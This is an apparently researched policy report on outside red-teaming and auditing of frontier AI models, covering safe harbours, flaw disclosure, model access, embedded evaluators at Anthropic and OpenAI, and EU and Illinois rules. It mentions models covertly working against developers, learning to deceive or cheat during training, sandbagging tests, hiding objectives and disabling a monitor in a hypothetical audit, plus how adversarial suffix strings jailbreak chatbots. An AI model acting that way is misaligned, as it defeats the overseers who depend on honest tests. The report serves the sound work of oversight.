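A fraudster who asks a model for phishing emails could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on how people behave. The developer can still sue someone who breaks the rules by using the emails, violating the law or never reporting the flaw. They argue that a malicious user gains nothing by claiming to be a researcher, because a court or reviewer would judge the user's conduct afterwards.

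This answer is convincing for the legal safe harbour, because developers rarely stop misuse by suing people and so give up little by promising not to sue researchers.

Reviewing conduct afterwards works less well for account suspensions. A developer suspends an account to stop ongoing harm, and a review weeks later cannot take back instructions the model has already given. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users without significant cost to the developer, which is why it calls for reviewers. The Copyright Office had a related concern about large numbers of unauthorised queries, since the developer pays for the computing and might respond by cutting back free or cheap access.

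A sensible compromise would be to require stricter checks for more dangerous research. A researcher studying gender bias could have only a right of appeal, while one who wants to try hundreds of times to extract biological instructions could need approval first. A university that approved such work would also have to accept responsibility for misuse, and a cautious one might turn down the most important projects.

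### What developers promise in 2026

Developers have partly adopted the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some safety research after reading an early draft of the paper. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside testers, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere protected some work beyond security research. The table combines their findings with the later bounties.

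| Developer | What it offers people who research safety | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic safety research; public bounty for some safety problems | 2025 for the safe harbour, 2026 for the bounty |
| Anthropic | Private bounty for universal jailbreaks, under an NDA | 2026 |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and adversarial attacks if the tester discloses flaws properly, but no explicit legal promise | 2025 |
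| Google | Legal protection for conventional security research only | 2025 |
| Meta | Legal protection for conventional security research only, with the company judging good faith | 2025 |

Researchers need a company to promise not to punish them for certain kinds of testing, separately from any bounty it pays for reporting flaws. Bounties can also be narrow. OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways to evade its account bans. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It would be hard to claim the bounty for a model's general tendency to give worse advice to women, because no discrete step can fix it.

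In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made legal promise that any company can use. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim.

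The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A bank with a chatbot built on another firm's model could authorise tests of its chatbot, but could not make the promise on that firm's behalf. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had adopted the new safe harbour. The promise deals mainly with legal risk and does not provide the independent reviewers that Longpre and colleagues wanted for disputes over accounts.

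### Where to report a flaw

A researcher with full legal protection may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described this problem at an October 2024 workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He had previously worked as a tester of conventional software, which had settled rules about whom to notify and when. When he found flaws in AI systems, he wrote a paper and posted it online. If other companies used a flawed model through an API, it was unclear whether he should tell only the developer or those companies as well.

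*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a group of specialists in machine learning, software security, law and policy, proposes three changes for general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that people use for many tasks). Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour. A central body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

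Adding certain strings of apparently random characters to a request can make four companies' models answer questions they normally refuse. Andy Zou and colleagues tried such strings on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard in a 2023 study that the Copyright Office considered.

If a researcher finds a string that jailbreaks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two invented companies, current policies require a separate approach to each company. OpenAI's public bounty excludes ordinary jailbreaks. Anthropic's private bounty might pay, but the researcher would have to accept an NDA that could prevent them from warning the other companies. The third company accepts reports only of conventional security flaws. The fourth offers its model as a free download and has no reporting programme. A start-up that has built a homework tutor on one of these models may hear nothing until the string appears on social media.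 In each report, the researcher also admits, under their own name, to breaking the company's terms of service.

Under the 2025 proposal, the same discovery would go through these steps:

1. The researcher fills in one report. It names the models and versions, explains how to reproduce the attack, gives the success rate on each model, and describes the harm that could follow.
2. The researcher sends it to the coordination centre, which forwards it to the four developers and to companies that build products on their models, including the start-up.
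3. Each developer tries the attack and replies. The safe harbour in its disclosure programme protects the researcher from legal action.
4. The developers prepare and announce their fixes under a common timetable.
5. At the deadline, the researcher publishes the general weakness and the success rates. The exact string stays private while it still works on a model in use.

People who have already downloaded the fourth developer's model would still have the vulnerable version. But everyone who can reduce the harm would hear about the vulnerability in time, and nobody would have to guess whom to tell.

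The centre would hold a collection of working attacks, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need money and the trust of competing companies. Telling more companies about an attack would protect more users but make a leak more likely. Existing institutions could do part of the work. Carnegie Mellon University already has a response team for AI security incidents. The team's technical director, Lauren McIlvenny, said at the workshop that ordinary secure development would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. The less familiar reports, about bias or dangerous advice, would need people with other expertise.

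### What testers cannot see from outside

Legal protection would not give uninvited researchers access to unreleased models, including those a company uses only internally, or to training records, internal test results or incident logs.

Even a released model is hard to study through a chat window or API. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model generated the refusal, or the website cut off the reply.

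Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets testers send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its parameters and the calculations it performs on each input. This lets testers search for attacks systematically and retrain the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. "Outside-the-box" access, as the paper calls it, covers information about the system, including its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

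Researchers with access to a model's internals can find attacks that a person typing into a chat window would be very unlikely to find. Zou and colleagues used the internals of downloadable models to calculate which random-looking strings would work, then tried the strings on closed models.

A later experiment at Anthropic supported the argument. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) that they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one with only an API failed. One failed team is not much evidence, though, and because it lacked both kinds of access, it is unclear which mattered more.

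Black-box testing has still produced important findings. Outsiders have shown that safeguards can fail in less widely spoken languages, and that customers can remove them with the customisation tools developers sell. Carlini described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that extracted part of a commercial model. But when outsiders find nothing, they may have missed a flaw that they would have found with access to the model's internals.

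Researchers can get white-box access without permission by using a model that is free to download. Longpre and colleagues found that much independent red-teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama models because researchers had no account to lose. Meta's Llama 2 licence, however, ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit. Results from an open model may not apply to a closed one with different training and safeguards.

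Developers worry that outsiders with access to a closed model's internals could steal or leak it. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to lower the risk, such as software that lets testers run analyses without copying the model, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts that penalise leaks. Each of these requires the developer's cooperation.

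## Do evaluators working inside AI companies gain independence?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to systems, documents or staff that other outsiders do not get. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with such evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The evaluators gained a lot of access, but their control over the rest of the work varies. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without the company's approval. OpenAI's assessors have shorter, narrower assignments, and OpenAI chooses which employees some of them may interview.

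### The bank examiner

The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies comes from banking, where regulators post examiners permanently inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Anthropic makes this comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank supervisors and embedded AI evaluators have fundamentally different jobs. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she explained that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. An embedded AI evaluator can only investigate and report, and has no legal power to stop the company from training or releasing a model.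 Hill said that if a company picked the evaluators, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions, the arrangement would look a lot like an internal compliance department.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW, told CNBC that his team has no veto over the unreleased models it tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others. But evaluators can record risks that the developer missed, which forces the developer to make an informed decision before release. An embedded evaluator can also put public pressure on the developer by publishing its findings. The right to publish therefore matters more to an AI evaluator than to a bank examiner, whose agency can act on a finding without making it public.

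### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, he proposed what he later called "embedded evaluators with employee-like access". They would report incidents and examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. He also described them as "permanent" and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic would adopt this step without waiting for its rivals.

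Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but that the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that the company should be able to protect sensitive information. These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. An evaluator with an agreed scope may have to negotiate before investigating a problem that extends into another team's work, which an employee who studies safety can usually do without negotiating.

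Some critics, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, question whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to go public. His objection also applies to embedded evaluators, because the companies choose them and write most of the rules.

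### The evaluators' letter and the October talks

Evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter in September: control over their own findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, according to Reuters. It appears to be the same letter that included a request for evaluators to avoid other significant business with AI companies.

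Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

The companies were worried that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since METR and a few other groups work with several developers. But another person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training is both a commercial secret and evidence of whether the model has learned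 to deceive. An employee also may not want to criticise a project to evaluators while a colleague is watching them.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that established evaluators control what they publish, and OpenAI said that it normally redacts only confidential information. Both statements could be true even if the two companies had asked for more control over publication a week earlier.

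### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. The day before, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic's staff may share other information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The company encourages this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

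METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information.

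Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Approval to publish | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | Required | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Not required, though Anthropic can redact | None announced |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Not required, though Anthropic can redact | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Starting with a small project makes sense when neither side knows the other, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic until Anthropic decides.

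According to Infobae, Anthropic has said that evaluators of its most advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. A tier 1 evaluator does not have that freedom to publish.

Anthropic has not said which tier Accenture's evaluators are in. When it named them in September, it had not settled the details of what they could see and how they would report their findings, according to Reuters. In October it described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early and more limited. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

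Security specialists disagreed about the METR agreement. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called it the best news he had seen all week. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Krell is probably right that METR will miss things, but a larger team would be hard to find, since METR has already committed more than a tenth of its full-time staff to Anthropic.

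### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the four firms would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

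**Apollo Research** will send six people for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. It will see relevant code and data, including models' written reasoning during training, and it can query model checkpoints. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

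Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, examining the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released outside the company. It will also read transcripts and safety case documents, which set out OpenAI's argument that its systems are safe enough. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, devices and workspace.

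Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results on internal-only models, even if such a model deceives its testers. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding actions that achieve a goal, which can also teach the model to cheat. METR can sample checkpoints, read training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. According to Mowshowitz, a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about scope.

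Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal calculations, will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the main audience for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more like a specialist supplier than an outside evaluator.

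### The agreements and the six questions

The table applies the six questions about independence to METR's work at Anthropic and the four OpenAI agreements.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | OpenAI | OpenAI |
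| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies laptops and offices | Unclear | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | METR's donors | Unclear |
| Who sets the scope? | METR, across risks, incidents and practices | Both sides: four claims | Both sides: OpenAI's alignment tests | Both sides choose the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Both sides, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers |
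| Who grants access? | Anthropic, at about the level of its risk teams | OpenAI, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI, which rules on requests for more | OpenAI, for the selected run | OpenAI, including models' internal calculations |
| Who decides the conclusions? | METR | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Unclear |
| Who controls publication? | METR, apart from redactions in fixed categories | Apollo, apart from redactions and some statements by staff | Transluce, apart from redactions and results on internal-only models | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Goodfire, for some findings |

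In all five arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluator and can withdraw its access. The agreements differ most in their scope and publication terms. METR has more freedom at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so an evaluator's reputation alone does not determine the terms it gets.

### Approved staff and approved interviewees

Transluce can embed only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can check them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are good reasons to screen someone who will read unreleased material. But a company could turn away a persistent critic and call it a conflict of interest. Transluce could guard against this by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on what grounds.

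Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo can publish what it learned from an approved conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

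An OpenAI engineer might tell an Apollo researcher over lunch that a team skipped a safety test before giving staff a new model. If the engineer is not on the approved list, the researcher has to involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth. After the dismissals in October, the engineer may decide to say no more.

If the engineer is on the list, the conversation can continue, and Apollo can then look for the missing test in any company records covered by its agreed access. If it can't find proof, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, correct it or refuse. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo might be able to write only that OpenAI would not confirm a statement about testing.

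An attestation has some value for readers because it formally commits the company to an account that later evidence could contradict, while the engineer may have misunderstood or repeated gossip. But the rule also gives OpenAI early notice of Apollo's findings and time to prepare its explanation.

An Anthropic engineer with the same story could tell it to METR's team as they would to a colleague. METR would still have to check the story, but could publish its conclusion unless the details fell into a redaction category.

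### Redactions, appeals and cooling-off periods

The rules on disclosing redactions have improved quickly. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, researchers from METR and Redwood had deep access during their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring systems in July and August, but OpenAI's staff accompanied them and their OpenAI devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

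Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions made a meaningful difference. Transluce also promises to report every request for more access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how the answer affected its findings. Regulators and journalists can learn from a list of refusals what to ask for, even though the list does not reveal what is in the missing documents.

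Transluce also has a defined appeal process for disagreements about access or redactions, which go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can raise a concern directly with the committee if the normal route is not enough. The committee sees the unredacted findings, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it is not a fully outside arbitrator. METR's main remedy at Anthropic is to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified.

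None of the companies' announced terms includes a cooling-off period, which would bar an evaluator from taking a job with the developer for some time after the assessment. The rule against working at two developers at once, which the companies discussed in October, would protect the developers' secrets, but evaluators might still be tempted to be kind to a future employer. If the rule applied to whole organisations, it would also have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving very few people able to compare the two companies from the inside.

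A one-year cooling-off period would be simple to enforce against individual evaluators, but it could make recruitment harder. Young researchers might hesitate to join a small nonprofit if the job barred them from the field's largest employers for a year. A shorter ban that covers only the company a person has just assessed would limit their job options less.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

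Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the OpenAI assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", and she objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews and messages matter because documents mostly help evaluators with questions they already know to ask.

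Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a main purpose of the evaluators Amodei had described. He still welcomes the programme and considers all four groups good choices.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Different terms can be reasonable, since someone who studies a training run needs different files from someone who reviews tests. Differences in publication rights are harder to justify, and they let a company give the least freedom to the assessors who bargain worst.

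The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also criticised the terms. In a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio, Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Both men are in a dispute with the company, but people with no such dispute read the terms the same way.

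OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those most important for assessing key safety claims.

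This is a fair defence of starting small, but it does not show that the access is employee-like. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that level. Apollo Research published an article on 8 November about the "persistent, deep access" that embedded evaluators need, but Apollo's pilot will last four months.

OpenAI has so far fallen short of Altman's promise. The next agreements should show whether this is a first step or the limit of what the company will accept. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions, but have not settled the details.

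### What the evaluators have published so far

None of the reports METR has published since 15 October clearly came out of the new arrangements. Its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October, so METR had probably done much of the work before it got the laptops. Apollo and Transluce have not yet reported.

The closest thing to a trial of the Anthropic agreement is a report METR published on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

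In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He said that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. He acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

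Some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk are therefore missing, as METR says in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, so readers can see METR's opinion that no such bottleneck is visible but cannot examine the reasons for it.

It is unclear whether the October agreement would allow all of these redactions. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as the grounds for redaction. If that list is complete, Anthropic could not easily have justified all its November cuts under the new rules, because a general account of what speeds up research need not reveal a model's architecture. If the agreement also covers training methods or research strategy, METR may have to make equally large cuts in future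 reports. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the exact categories.

### Does closeness weaken an evaluator's judgement?

More access can also bring evaluators too close to the company they evaluate. Hill acknowledged that resident bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and that after a crisis critics often accuse supervisors of having grown too close to the banks. AI evaluators may be more vulnerable to this because they lack an examiner's legal authority and rely on the goodwill of the company's staff.

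An embedded evaluator could lose independence without any pressure from the company. Someone who sits beside the safety team for months sees how hard they work and learns why they postponed fixes. Even if each explanation is reasonable, an evaluator who has heard many of them may stop noticing how many problems remain unfixed.

No study has measured this effect among embedded AI evaluators because they are too new. The risk is a reason to choose the length of an assignment carefully, but it would be a poor reason to keep evaluators out, since an outsider with little information is easier to mislead than a well-informed one. Short visits leave less time for friendships to form, but the evaluator sees less and may need the company's consent to return. Transluce, for example, will write its first report while hoping for broader access in 2027. A permanent team does not need consent to return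 but has more time to adopt the company's assumptions.

Evaluators could regularly replace some of their embedded staff and keep others long enough to preserve their knowledge. They could also ask colleagues who have never worked at the company to review the evidence and rate its seriousness before the embedded team shares its view. If these reviewers repeatedly rated incidents as more serious than the embedded team did, the team might have become too forgiving, or it might know something missing from the records. The reviewers would also need access to confidential records, and a group of METR's size has few people to spare for rotation or review.

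## What would standards and laws change?

An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI has only the rights that the company agreed to, and the next evaluator may get fewer. Standards and laws can set minimum terms before anyone negotiates. Evaluators and developers have both written standards, but no developer has to follow them. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the European Commission can already test some models even if the developer objects. But most of the new American rules concern audits that check whether a company follows the law and its own safety policy, and an auditor can do that without attacking a model.

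### A standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that test AI. In its launch invitation, the forum promised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND, among others. The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets conditions for the evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to the model and the openness of its report. An evaluator that cannot meet a condition is expected to disclose this, so that readers can allow for it.

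SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, while AEF-1 often calls for at least 20. Someone who reads only that SecureBio tested the model will probably trust the result too much. Disclosing the shortfall corrects this, and if several evaluators disclose the same shortfall at the same developer, the company can't easily dismiss it as bad luck.

AEF-1 does little to get SecureBio the missing 16 days. It commits the evaluators who adopt it, but the developer still sets the launch date. An evaluator could refuse to work with so little time, but the developer might then hire someone less strict or release the model with no outside test at all. Refusing would put more pressure on the developer if all the main evaluators in a field did it, since a developer that needs biologists has few alternatives.

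### What developers offer

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, asks for less. Its 2025 guidance describes a process in which a company's staff first assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards. Outsiders can confirm the staff's conclusions, test the model by their own methods or supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate". The developer decides when that is, so a company could follow the guidance without ever inviting outsiders.

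OpenAI's principles of September 2026 call for editorial independence, which gives assessors more control over their conclusions. But under both documents, outsiders can assess a system only if the developer agrees.

Developers also want time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. As in computer security, the delay should have a fixed deadline. It should apply only to details that help an attacker, and not, for example, to a finding that staff skipped a promised test.

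### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more demanding kind of check. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, an institute that develops methods for auditing AI companies. His 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not every author endorses every claim.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and assess its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

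| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company manages its risks as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
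| 3 | Evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

At level 1, an auditor could attack the checkpoint of the invented model and report that it turned off the program monitoring it in 6 of 100 trials, but would have to trust the company that its staff were using the same checkpoint. At level 2, the auditor could also read incident records and interview the staff. At higher levels, the auditor would also check whether the records were complete, and at level 4 the auditor would find the problem even if the records were forged. The Hugging Face investigators learned how many transcripts they were missing only by checking whether their records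 were complete.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most advanced models. This would change little for Anthropic or OpenAI, but would be a big step for the five companies that named no outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

The proposal also addresses several of the pressures on red teamers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. A finding would expire once the facts behind it changed.

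Full reports would go to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public could get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues think that many safety details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so they want outsiders to be able to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing all the evidence. This makes the auditor's independence more important, because readers have little other basis for judging the company's safety.

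### Europe's rules on testing

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to red-team. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, which the developer's own staff can do.

The EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. A company that signs the Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks. It may go without them if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it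 complies with the Act.

According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI notes that the Code requires adequate access, information and time for these evaluators. The Code does not define in practical terms what counts as adequate. A developer might consider API access enough, but METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 shows what that can miss. The Future of Life Institute (2026) recalls METR's warning that its test was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by a model. METR also said it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. The institute concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

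The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act if the developer's documents do not show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

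Article 92 is the only one of these measures under which the developer can neither choose the evaluator nor refuse the evaluation. However, it only lets the Commission investigate and does not require it to test every model or publish its findings.

### Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but that Illinois is the first state to require them to hire an independent auditor every year.

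The duty starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, so the largest developers would hardly notice the cost and would probably care more about the publicity.

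The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the risks of models the company uses internally. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on what happens to the report, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), which was written before the governor signed. A developer has to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. MINT Lab describes the public document as a summary.

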